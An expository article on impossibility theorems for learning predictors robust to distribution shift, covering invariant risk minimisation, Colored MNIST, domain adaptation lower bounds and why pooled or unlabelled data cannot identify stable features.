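# Impossibility results for learning predictors that are robust to distribution shift

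## What it means to learn a predictor that survives a shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced a predictor's training data and the distribution of the data it is used on. For example, a hospital might fit a diagnostic model to last year's patients and apply it to this year's, or a company might fit an image classifier to photographs from one country and sell it in another. Standard learning theory guarantees that if a predictor from a suitably limited class does well on enough examples from a distribution, it will very probably do well on further examples from the same distribution, but this guarantee doesn't apply once the distribution changes.

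A family of theorems shows why there is no general guarantee that a learned predictor will survive a shift. In many settings, two different states of the world would produce exactly the same training data but require different predictors. The theorems differ mainly in the data they assume the learner has, from unlabelled examples of the new distribution to labelled data from many sources. Each theorem no longer holds under a suitable extra assumption, so the theorems also help identify which assumptions robustness depends on, including when the question is what objective a trained agent has acquired.

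*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a widely used example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

### Risk, environments and stable features

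Write X for the input, Y for the label and f for a predictor, which maps inputs to guesses about the label. P_train is the joint distribution of X and Y in training, and P_test is their joint distribution in use. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on each guess, and the risk of f under a distribution P is its average loss there:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default method in machine learning, chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data, without using P_test.

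No method would work if P_test could be anything, so an analysis has to fix a set of possible test distributions. The worst-case risk of f is its largest risk over that set. How hard it is to keep this risk low depends on the set. One much-studied choice is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input does not. Even covariate shift can be hard to handle if the new inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of values that the distribution can produce.

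Training data often come from several sources with different distributions, such as different hospitals or years. Each source is a training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country in which 80% of cow pictures show pasture and another in which 90% do. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unreliable, but a learner can't detect it if the photographs are pooled. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely destroy such information. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

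A stable (or "invariant") feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same in every distribution under consideration. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change. Whether a feature is stable or spurious depends on the set of distributions, so background colour is stable for someone who will only photograph cows in Ireland. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) note in *ZIN* that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature. They adopt a common one, in which the invariant features are the direct causes of the label. Explaining that choice requires some concepts from causal inference.

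### Causes, effects and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. For example, it might set X₂ to a constant or change σ². Each intervention yields a new distribution, so interventions are a natural way to generate a set of test distributions from one model.

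Suppose the training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the learner fits a linear predictor. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), so the weight on X₂ is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Using both variables fits the training data far better. With σ² = 10, the mean squared error is about 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. ERM therefore puts nearly all its weight on X₂, the effect. If an intervention then sets X₂ to one million, the predictor that uses both variables is off by roughly 900,000, while the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same mean squared error as before. Y = X₁ is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk over all interventions on X₁ and X₂ and all changes to the label's noise within a finite range.

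In general, as in the example, interventions on variables other than the label do not change the label's distribution given all its direct causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a short proof in the linear case. Such interventions replace only the equations of other variables, so the label's own equation, Y := g(direct causes, noise), stays the same. The noise keeps its distribution, and it stays independent of the direct causes as long as the model has no cycles, because then nothing upstream of Y depends on Y's noise. So when the direct causes take the values c, the label is distributed as g(c, noise) with or without the intervention.

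Every condition in this argument matters. An intervention on the label's own equation can arbitrarily change how the label depends on its causes. The predictor must also use all of the label's direct causes. If A causes B and B causes Y, a predictor that uses A alone fails when B is instead set by a coin toss. And if the learner does not observe one of the direct causes, the label's distribution given the remaining ones may shift.

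Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, connect stability to worst-case risk. They consider a set S of features whose relation to the label is the same in every distribution under consideration, with the distributions otherwise almost unrestricted. They prove that predicting the average label given S minimises the worst-case squared error. This is because each distribution has a twin, also under consideration, in which S and the label behave as before but all other features are pure noise. In the twin, no predictor beats the one that uses S alone, so relying on other features cannot lower the worst-case error. The result depends on allowing such a broad set of distributions. If the interventions are known to be mild, a predictor that also uses effects of the label can have lower worst-case risk.

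### Colored MNIST

Most of the discussion in this field can be tied to Colored MNIST, an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped it with probability 25% to get the final label. They then coloured the image red or green according to the final label, mismatching the two with a probability that depended on the environment.

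| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

This is the three-variable chain again, with shape (the stable feature) as the cause of the label and colour (the spurious feature) as its effect. Predicting from shape alone is right 75% of the time in every environment. Predicting from colour alone is right 85% of the time on an equal mix of the training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, much worse than guessing. A network given only grey versions of the images scored 73.0% in the test.

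The ERM network's behaviour is the right response to its training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and compute what ERM does with unlimited data. When the two bits disagree in training, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the best predictor for the training distribution follows colour, though with less confidence than when the bits agree. On the test distribution, this predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its squared loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that uses shape and 0.5 for one that ignores the image and always outputs zero.

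### Two worlds with the same data

ERM is only one method, so a better one might succeed where it fails. The impossibility theorems apply to all methods, and most of their proofs follow the same pattern.

The argument uses two worlds, A and B, each with its own training and test distributions. The first step is to construct them so that whatever the learner receives has the same distribution in both, which makes them observationally equivalent. The second step is to show that no predictor does well in both, for instance that the test risks satisfy R_A(f) + R_B(f) ≥ 2c for every predictor f. A learner is a procedure that turns data into a predictor, using only the data and possibly its own randomness. Because the data has the same distribution in both worlds, so does the predictor the learner returns. Its expected test risks in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 2c, so in at least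 one world the expected risk is at least c.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a nearly minimal example of the pattern. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then given photographs in which that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The rule "x" and the rule "x XOR y", which reverses the answer whenever the pixel is yellow, agree on every training image and disagree on every new one. Suppose the first rule gives the correct labels in world A and the second gives them in world B. On each new image, any predictor is right in exactly one of the two worlds, so its error rates in the two worlds sum to 1, c is one half, and no learner is guaranteed to do better than chance in both.

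We recognise World B as absurd because of what we know about pixels and animals, and the training images contain none of that knowledge. A theorem of this kind matters in practice to the extent that a sensible person could not dismiss its second world. For Colored MNIST, the natural alternative is a world in which colour is stable and shape is spurious, which is much harder to dismiss than World B.

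*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) defines generalisation for a given class of structural causal models and set of interventions. It is possible if, for every ε > 0, there is a single function whose worst-case risk over the interventions is within ε of the lowest achievable in every model of the class that yields the given training distribution. A two-worlds proof shows that generalisation is impossible by constructing two such models and showing that, for some ε, no single function meets this condition in both.

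Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is an earlier example of this pattern from philosophy. Under the original definition, as given in *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997), a thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a fixed date, or blue and first observed on or after that date. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so past observations fit the prediction that the next emerald will be green just as well as the prediction that it will be grue.

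### Why a larger sample does not help

Collecting more data, a familiar way to improve poor performance in machine learning, reduces sampling error but does not solve the problem of distribution shift. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, a learner with 10,000 images can estimate the 85% agreement between colour and label with a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points. With a million images, the standard error falls to about 0.04 points. Neither estimate helps the learner predict whether the agreement will be 10% next year.

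Econometricians have kept the two problems apart since Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949, as Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Koopmans supposed that the researcher knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which growing samples approach but never reach. A quantity is identifiable if that distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If they do not, the problem is one of identification, and a larger sample cannot solve it. The two-worlds proofs also assume that the learner knows the distribution, and they show that two different worlds could have produced it.

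Inputs outside the training support are the plainest case. Manski (1992) observes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that changing the label's distribution at such an input does not change the distribution of the data. A statistical test can find a model's errors within the support, but failure outside it is "inherently not detectable". Telling rival models apart requires data gathered where they disagree. One labelled photograph with a yellow corner is enough to distinguish the two pixel worlds, which even a billion more with red corners could not do.

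Identification can also be partial. Suppose a fifth of the people in a survey do not answer, and 60% of the rest answer yes. The true share of yes in the population is then between 48% and 68%, and surveying more people would not narrow that range. Such a bound may be enough to act on. With Colored MNIST, someone who knew that colour would always agree with the label at least 80% of the time could do better by following colour than by following shape, even without knowing the exact figure.

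### What can break the pattern

Manski summarizes the logic of empirical inference as assumptions + data → conclusions. If the data are the same in both worlds, the conclusions have to rest on the assumptions, which can enter at either step of the proof.

Some assumptions rule out one of the worlds. For example, if the label is known to be a linear function of the inputs, then two linear functions that agree on a rich enough training support agree everywhere. An inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one of several predictors that fit equally well, has a similar effect when it suits the world the learner is in. A preference for rules that use few features selects "x" over "x XOR y", which would be the wrong choice in world B. Other assumptions, such as the 80% floor on colour, limit the shift enough that one predictor works tolerably well in both worlds. Giving the learner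 more kinds of information can also make the worlds distinguishable. The most studied addition is a label that records which environment each example came from. Invariant risk minimisation uses these environment labels to look for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

Richer data do not remove the need for an assumption about the test distribution. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that a researcher can test whether a set of features has the same relation to the label across the training environments, but cannot use the training data to test whether that relation will hold in the test environment. They believe that without an assumption of this type, a learner can conclude nothing nontrivial about an environment from which it has no data.

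## What unlabelled data from the new distribution cannot settle

A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model on this year's patients usually has their records before it has their diagnoses. From the records, it can learn how often each kind of input occurs under P_test, but not which labels go with each. Researchers call learning from labelled training data and unlabelled test data "unsupervised domain adaptation".

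From unlabelled test images in Colored MNIST, a learner could detect that shape, colour or both have changed their relation to the label, but not which. Shape and colour point to the same label in 67.5% of the pooled training images but in only 30% of the test images, a fall too large to occur if both relations had stayed the same. In fact colour changed, but the same mix of shapes and colours would arise if colour still agreed with the label 85% of the time and shape only 21%, in which case a predictor should follow colour.

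Covariate shift doesn't hold in either of these worlds. If it did, the learner could look up how often each label occurs with each combination of shape and colour in the training data, since all four combinations appear there. Such a lookup doesn't work when few inputs ever recur, and several theorems show that covariate shift then guarantees little.

### Three assumptions about the shift

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions meant to make adaptation possible. Two of them refer to a class H of candidate classifiers. In the paper's examples, H contains the threshold functions on the unit interval, which output 1 for inputs below some cut-off and 0 for the rest. Err_train(h) and Err_test(h) denote the error rates of a classifier h under the training and test distributions.

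- Covariate shift: each input has the same label probabilities under P_train and P_test.
- Similar inputs: take any two classifiers in H and the set of inputs on which they disagree. The probability of this set under P_train differs from its probability under P_test by at most a small number d. For thresholds, these sets are intervals.
- A shared classifier: some h in H has low error on both distributions, so that λ, the smallest value of Err_train(h) + Err_test(h) over H, is small.

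Similar inputs and a shared classifier are enough together. An earlier theorem, which Ben-David (2012) reviews in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the following bound for every h in H:

Err_test(h) ≤ Err_train(h) + d + λ.

To see why, let h* be the classifier that attains λ. On test inputs, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher on test inputs than on training inputs, and on training inputs they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. So if d and λ are small, ordinary ERM on the training data works, and the learner doesn't need to adapt.

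This argument does not assume covariate shift. Much work on adaptation did, so Ben-David and colleagues asked whether that assumption could replace either of the other two, and proved that it cannot.

### The odd and even points

Let the unit interval contain equally spaced points, numbered from left to right. Let P_train be uniform over N odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and let P_test be uniform over N even-numbered points, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs under both distributions, so none can have conflicting label probabilities. The inputs are also similar in the required sense, because odd and even points alternate and the probabilities of any interval under the two distributions therefore differ by at most 1/N. With 500 points of each kind, d is at most 0.002. Yet a threshold that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on all or nearly all of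 the test data, and λ is 1 − 1/N.

So far this only shows that ERM can fail. To defeat every learner, Ben-David and colleagues use two labellings, g and g′. Both give the odd points label 0, but g gives every even point label 1 and g′ gives every even point label 0. The resulting theorem is that for every ε > 0 there are a labelled training distribution and an unlabelled test distribution such that, for every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling f has these properties:

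1. The distance d is at most ε.
2. Covariate shift holds.
3. With probability at least 1/2 over the samples, the learner's test error is at least 1/2.

The same pair of distributions works against every learner, and only the labels of the test points depend on the learner and the sample sizes. The theorem covers every class H whose VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that H can label in all possible ways) is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

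The proof follows the two-worlds pattern, with g and g′ as the worlds. Every classifier labels each even point correctly in exactly one world, so its two test errors add up to 1. For a deterministic learner (the argument extends to randomized ones), each possible sample therefore leads either to an error of at least 1/2 under g or to an error above 1/2 under g′, but not both. This splits the samples into two groups, and each group has the same probability in both worlds. At least one group has probability at least 1/2, and f is the labelling, g or g′, that defines that group.

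If the learner could assume a small λ, it could rule out g, because no threshold does well on both distributions when g gives the true labels. It could then safely output 0 everywhere.

A companion theorem still assumes covariate shift and a small λ but lets the input distributions differ. It requires that, on some part of the input space, H can pick out more than two sets, each nested inside the next, as thresholds do. It reaches the same conclusion, that for every ε there is a pair of input distributions such that, for every learner and sample size, some labelling with λ ≤ ε makes the learner's error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

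Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over the unit interval, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. All test inputs come from the last tenth of the interval. Within that tenth, the training inputs lie on odd points and the test inputs on even points, so the covariate shift assumption does not determine the test labels. If the test labels are all 1, the classifier that always outputs 1 is wrong on 20% of training inputs and on no test inputs. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.7 is wrong on 10% of training inputs and on no test inputs. So λ is at most 0.2 in both cases, and narrowing the last two intervals makes it arbitrarily small. A small λ means that some threshold does well on both distributions, but the two candidates here give opposite labels to every test input.

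### When reweighting helps and when it harms

A standard way to use unlabelled test data is to reweight the training examples so that their inputs resemble the test inputs, and then apply ERM to the weighted data. If covariate shift holds and every test input can also occur in training, then with weights P_test(x)/P_train(x), the expected weighted loss on the training distribution equals the risk on the test distribution.

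The construction with the three strips shows how this can go wrong. Without weights, ERM picks the threshold at 0.7, because it is wrong on only 10% of the training data. Reweighting shifts nearly all the weight to the last tenth, where the training labels are 1, so the learner outputs 1 there. If the test labels are also 1, reweighting cuts the test error from 100% to nearly 0. If they are 0, it raises the error from 0 to nearly 100%. The learner receives the same data either way, so it can't tell whether to reweight. (In the original version of these two examples, training inputs cover the last tenth completely, so the task that reweighting ruins violates covariate shift. The odd and even points remove this defect.)

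Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, describes the same danger in terms of the bound. Reweighting is meant to reduce the distance between training and test inputs, but it can increase λ by an arbitrary amount, and a learner cannot in general estimate λ without test labels. Stavropoulos does not reweight the training distribution and derives a bound without the term for training error. The method looks for a predictor h that, for every f in H, disagrees with f on test inputs at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the training distribution. The test error of h is then at most λ plus a small amount, and in the worst case no method can avoid the λ term.

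Reweighting can also fail for a reason unrelated to identification. A large network can often fit every training example, however the examples are weighted. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, for overparameterised linear models and wide networks, reweighted training produces almost the same model as ERM. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to the usual loss functions, such as the logistic loss, whose tails shrink exponentially. Losses with polynomial tails restore the effect of the weights. Better engineering can therefore solve this problem, but no loss function would help with the three strips.

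### How much depends on disjoint supports

The test inputs in these constructions never occur in training, whereas real distributions may overlap. Ben-David and colleagues say they left out overlap only for clarity, and that giving each missing point a very small weight would create overlap without changing the phenomena.

Suppose the training distribution puts a total probability of one in a billion on the even points. It now covers the whole test support, but a million training examples have at most a 0.1% chance of including an even point. For this fixed pair of distributions, a learner with enough data would eventually learn the labels, so the failure is no longer permanent. But a guarantee in the paper's sense requires a sample size, fixed in advance, that works for all pairs of distributions satisfying the assumptions. Any such size is too small if the probability on the even points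 is low enough.

A positive lower bound on the overlap is more useful. Let C be the smallest value of P_train(x)/P_test(x) over the test inputs. Ben-David notes that under covariate shift, every classifier h satisfies Err_test(h) ≤ Err_train(h)/C. A learner that can drive its training error to zero therefore needs no test data. If some training error is unavoidable, the bound may be useless. With C = 0.1 and a training error of 10%, it allows a test error of 100%, which is the error unweighted ERM has in the example where reweighting succeeds.

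In intermediate cases, overlap thins out without vanishing. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) studies how to estimate an average over the new distribution, and measures overlap by an exponent γ. When γ is below 1, the error can shrink no faster than about n^(−γ), where n is the sample size, however smooth the function that links inputs to outcomes. At γ = 1/4, halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data.

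### A sample requirement that grows with the domain

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that adaptation can need enormous samples even with generous overlap. The full proof is in Ruth Urner's doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013). The set X of possible inputs is finite, and the learner knows a great deal:

- Covariate shift holds, and each input has a fixed label.
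- Every input is at least half as probable in training as in the test distribution.
- All test inputs have the same label, so a single labelled test example would be enough to learn the task.

Suppose that the learner has s labelled training examples and t unlabelled test examples, and has to achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is at most 1/4. The theorem states that no learner can do this for all such tasks if

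s + t < √(ln 2 · |X|) − 1.

With a trillion possible inputs, the learner needs more than 830,000 examples. If the inputs are black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, there are 2^784 possible inputs and the learner needs about 10^118 examples.

In the hard tasks, an arbitrary half of X has label 0 and the other half has label 1. Training inputs come from all of X, but test inputs come from only one of these halves. A learner can tell which half only if a test input also appears in the labelled sample, where its label shows the half it belongs to. By the birthday paradox, such an overlap becomes likely once the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of |X|.

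Urner makes this rigorous with the "Left/Right problem", where the task is to decide which of two distributions a sample came from, given a left sample from one and a right sample from the other. A good adaptation learner could solve this problem if we labelled the left points 0 and the right points 1, held back one point of the third sample, and gave the learner the rest of that sample as unlabelled test data. The learner's label for the held-back point would then tell us which distribution the third sample came from. Since nobody can solve the Left/Right problem without repeated points, nobody can solve the adaptation problem without them either.

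The result also limits reweighting. A learner that knew the ratio P_test(x)/P_train(x) at every input could solve these tasks, so estimating the ratio well enough to solve them must take samples at least this large.

This result is consistent with the upper bound from the previous theorems because λ is large here. The learner knows that a constant classifier is perfect on the test distribution, but every constant classifier is wrong on half of the training distribution. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objects that the proof has no implications for tasks that would be efficiently learnable without a shift. The objection is fair, because the training labels are an arbitrary split of X, and a learner would have to memorise much of the domain even without a shift. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee from overlap and knowledge of the test task, but it leaves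 open how hard adaptation is when the training task has a simple rule.

Smoothness is one way to add structure. If inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and points with opposite labels are always at least 1/L apart, (L + 1)^d replaces |X| in the bound. This helps in low dimensions, but with L = 9 and 20 dimensions the bound still requires about 8 billion examples.

Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the large sample can be unlabelled. On a finite domain X, the learner discards each training example whose input is missing from the unlabelled test sample, and applies ERM to the rest. If H contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution, the number of labels needed depends on the VC dimension of H, the overlap and the desired accuracy, but not on |X|. The unlabelled sample has to grow slightly faster than |X|.

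All these theorems concern the worst labelling, which may be rare in practice. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead put a probability distribution over tasks and prove a lower bound on a learner's average test error. The bound depends on how uncertain the test labels remain after the learner has seen its samples. In the example of the odd and even points, if g and g′ are equally probable, every learner has an average error of one half. If g′ has a probability of 99%, a learner that always outputs 0 has an average error of 1%. Average error is a more realistic measure of difficulty when there is a defensible prior. But the samples are equally probable under g and g′, so the 99% has to come from some other source.

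### Matching the representations

The upper bound has also inspired a different family of methods, which try to reduce d by learning a representation in which training and test inputs look alike, while keeping the training error low. In domain-adversarial training, one network learns to tell the two kinds of input apart, and another adjusts the representation to make that harder. Both d and the training error can become very small this way, but λ now depends on the representation too.

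Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple counterexample. Training inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 classifies both sets perfectly. A representation that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones makes both sets uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. But the upper half of this interval has label 1 in training and label 0 in the test, and the lower half has the reverse. The training and test errors of any classifier on this representation therefore add up to 1, so a classifier that fits the training data perfectly gets every test input wrong.

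A different representation would have avoided this failure. But when label frequencies differ between the two distributions, every matched representation forces some error. Suppose 50% of training cases and 90% of test cases have label 1. If the representations match exactly, any classifier that uses them outputs 1 equally often on both distributions. Its error on each is at least the gap between how often it outputs 1 and how often 1 is correct, so the two errors add up to at least 40 percentage points.

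Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matches. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Let D_Y be this distance between the label distributions in training and test, and D_Z the distance between the distributions of the representation. If D_Y is at least D_Z, then

Err_train + Err_test ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

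Computing predictions from the representation cannot increase the distance between the two distributions, so the distributions of predictions are at most D_Z apart. Within each distribution, the distance between the true and predicted label frequencies is at most the square root of the error rate. By the triangle inequality, D_Y is at most D_Z plus the two square roots, and the result follows by algebra. Because the bound is so general, it can be weak. In the example with 50% and 90%, it gives a minimum of only about 7 percentage points, and in the counterexample with the shifted intervals it gives zero, because the label frequencies are equal there.

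Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairs of training and test collections, drawn from three collections of digit images whose label frequencies differ. Test accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. This fits the theorem but is not a clean test of it, because the collections also differ in other ways. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) proposes a weaker aim than matching, which is to measure how much of the test distribution's support the training distribution's support covers. This measure does not penalize differences in frequency within the shared support.

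### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more modest goal is to estimate an existing classifier's accuracy on the new distribution, so that its users know when to stop trusting it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is in general no easier than finding the best predictor. Suppose the learner knows P_train and the distribution of test inputs exactly. They prove that the test accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift together determine the label probabilities for every test input.

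If the available information determines the label probabilities, it also determines every classifier's accuracy. Conversely, suppose two different sets of label probabilities, p and p′, remain possible. Take the classifier that outputs 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under p than under p′, and 1 wherever it is less probable. This classifier has a strictly higher error under p than under p′, so the available information doesn't determine its accuracy. A particular classifier can still have the same accuracy under both. In the example with odd and even points, a classifier that outputs 1 on exactly half of the even points is wrong half the time under both g and g′.

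The same problem arises with two common assumptions about the shift. Suppose half the patients in the training data are ill, and a test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. At a new clinic, 68% of results are positive. Under label shift, the frequency of the illness changes but the test's positive rates among the ill and among the healthy do not, so 80% of the new patients are ill. Under covariate shift, the proportion of ill patients among those with a given result stays the same, so 61% of the new patients are ill. A classifier that declares everyone ill is therefore wrong either 20% or 39% of the time, and the unlabelled results are equally consistent with both figures. Garg and colleagues make this point with a mixture of two normal distributions. Because of a sign error in their derivation, they state too strongly that the two assumptions give different errors for every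 classifier. In the clinic, a classifier that follows the test result is wrong 20% of the time under both. Their impossibility result is unaffected, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the fraction of held-out training examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. It then estimates the test error as the fraction of unlabelled test examples below the same threshold. Across image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a toy model where only the strength of a spurious correlation changes, and show that it overestimates accuracy in the same model if the range of the stable feature shrinks. More recent methods are still mostly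 heuristic, according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026). Their good benchmark results are evidence about the shifts in those benchmarks, so a user has to judge whether the next shift will be similar.

A small number of test labels avoids the problem. Labels for 1,000 randomly chosen test cases give a classifier's error rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise recommends checking performance on labelled data from the new distribution when nothing restricts the shift. Its recommendation is for methods that output a set of plausible labels and aim to include the right one with a stated probability for each class.

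## Why pooled training data do not show which features are stable

A learner with no data from the new distribution, labelled or unlabelled, has to rely on its training data alone. These data often come from several environments but reach the learner pooled, with their labels but no record of which environment each example came from. Even if a spurious feature's relation to the label differs between these environments, the learner observes only the average relation, and many different sets of environments can produce the same average.

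### One set of probabilities from two worlds

Lin and colleagues show this with two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and a binary label. Two environments contribute half of the data each.

- In world A, X₁ is the stable feature. It is a fair coin toss, and the label agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ is an effect of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second.
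- In world B, X₂ is the stable feature. It is a fair coin toss, and the label agrees with it 85% of the time in both environments. X₁ is an effect of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

World A is the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. When its environments are pooled, X₂ agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, and when world B's are pooled, X₁ agrees 75% of the time on average. So after pooling, X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time and X₂ 85% of the time in both worlds. Whether X₁ agrees with the label is also independent of whether X₂ does in both worlds, so the joint probabilities are products of the individual ones.

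| Which features agree with the label | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.0375 |

The two labels are equally common in both worlds, so these four numbers determine the whole distribution of the merged data. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test environment.

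| Rule | Test accuracy in world A | Test accuracy in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow X₁ | 75% | 10% |
| Follow X₂ | 10% | 85% |

A learner that knew the 10% figure, but not which feature it applied to, could do a little better than chance. Its best strategy would be to predict the opposite of the two features when they agree, and to choose between them nearly at random when they disagree. This guarantees about 55% accuracy in both worlds, which is the most any rule can guarantee.

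Environment labels would remove the ambiguity. In world A, the learner would see that X₁'s agreement stays at 75% across environments while X₂'s rises from 80% to 90%. In world B, it would see that X₂'s agreement stays at 85% while X₁'s falls from 80% to 70%.

### Swapping the roles of the features

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem in this example is general. For any world that produces the pooled data from some stable and some spurious features, there is another world that produces exactly the same pooled data but has a different set of stable features, including at least one that is spurious in the first world.

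The proof constructs the second world by reversing the order in which the variables arise. In the simplest case, with a single stable feature, it goes as follows:

1. Draw the old spurious features from their pooled distribution. They are now the causes of the label.
2. Draw a random number η₁ between 0 and 1. Set the label to the smallest value y for which the pooled probability of a label no greater than y, given the old spurious features, is at least η₁. This gives the label its pooled distribution given those features.
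3. Draw a second random number η₂ and use it in the same way to produce the old stable feature, given the label and the old spurious features.

Multiplying the three distributions gives

P(spurious) × P(label | spurious) × P(stable | label, spurious),

which by the chain rule of probability is the original joint distribution. If there are several stable features, the proof changes the role of only one of them and leaves the others as causes of the label.

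The argument assumes that the label is a single number and lets the structural equations take any form. If there is good reason to restrict that form, a learner might be able to rule out the second world. The proof also constructs only the pooled distribution, but it is usually easy to divide this into separate environments. If the cases with η₂ below one half form one environment and the rest form another, the label depends on its new causes in the same way in both, while the old stable feature's relation to the label generally differs.

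### Knowing the form of the shift is not enough

*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that quantifies how much accuracy a learner loses, which the theorem of Lin and colleagues does not. The result also assumes that the learner knows what kind of shift to expect. The test distribution can differ from the training distribution only in how a spurious feature, which the paper calls a nuisance, relates to the label. The joint distribution of the label and the stable features stays the same, and so does the way the features combine to form the input.

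Their theorem states that for every learning algorithm there is a family of distributions of this kind where one predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, given unlimited labelled data from one member, is at most 50% accurate on some other member.

The proof uses two families of distributions. In both, the label is a fair coin toss and the input is a pair of numbers, a stable feature and a nuisance. The stable feature comes first in one family and second in the other. The stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the nuisance agrees with probability ρ, which varies between members of a family. When ρ is 0.9, the two families give the same distribution, which is used for training.

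Puli and colleagues check all 16 ways to predict the label from two bits. In the first family, only the rule that copies the first bit is more than 50% accurate both when ρ is 0 and when ρ is 1. In the second family, that rule is always wrong when ρ is 0.

A shorter argument, which also covers randomised rules, is to test on ρ = 0.1 and average the results over the two families. Whether the two numbers match or differ, each is then right half the time. Every rule therefore has an average accuracy of exactly 50%, so its accuracy is 50% or less in at least one family.

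### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

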